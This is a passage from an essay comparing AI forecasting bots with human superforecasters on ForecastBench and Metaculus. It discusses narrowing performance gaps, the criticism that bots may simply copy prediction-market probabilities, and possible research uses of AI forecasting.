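| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
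| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are small enough to be due to chance. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to +2.37 for the spring gap, so either side could have had a small advantage. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Rankings against the public are easier to misread. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. The strongest bots do better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third in a recent Cup, behind two people.

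Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, is another person who doubted the method itself a year before it worked. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He also suspected they might be the wrong tool, because they seemed poor at producing insights of their own. He withdrew this in August 2026 in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), citing the open mathematical problems that models had since solved.

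The most serious criticism of the parity result is that, on some ForecastBench questions, forecasters are given the current probability from a prediction market and can do well by copying it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those market probabilities. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, but an independent analysis supports it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 would seem to beat the market by luck, and after allowing for this, none did. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the two may be level partly because neither adds much information to the market probability.

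AI forecasters do best on questions with published market prices or long data series. The claim that human-style invention needs a breakthrough has neither, so an AI's 70% on it would be much less well supported than its 70% on an election. Asking many AIs wouldn't necessarily help, since they have learned from much the same text. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten.

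AI could be more useful for work that people find tedious. It could ask the same model in 50 different wordings how likely a milestone is to need a breakthrough, then check whether the probabilities are consistent. It could also forecast hundreds of small questions about data efficiency that resolve within a year. Researchers could also train a model only on text from before 2017 and ask it which of the AI Impacts milestones would need a new invention. That would test long-run forecasts without waiting decades, provided the training data contained no later text.
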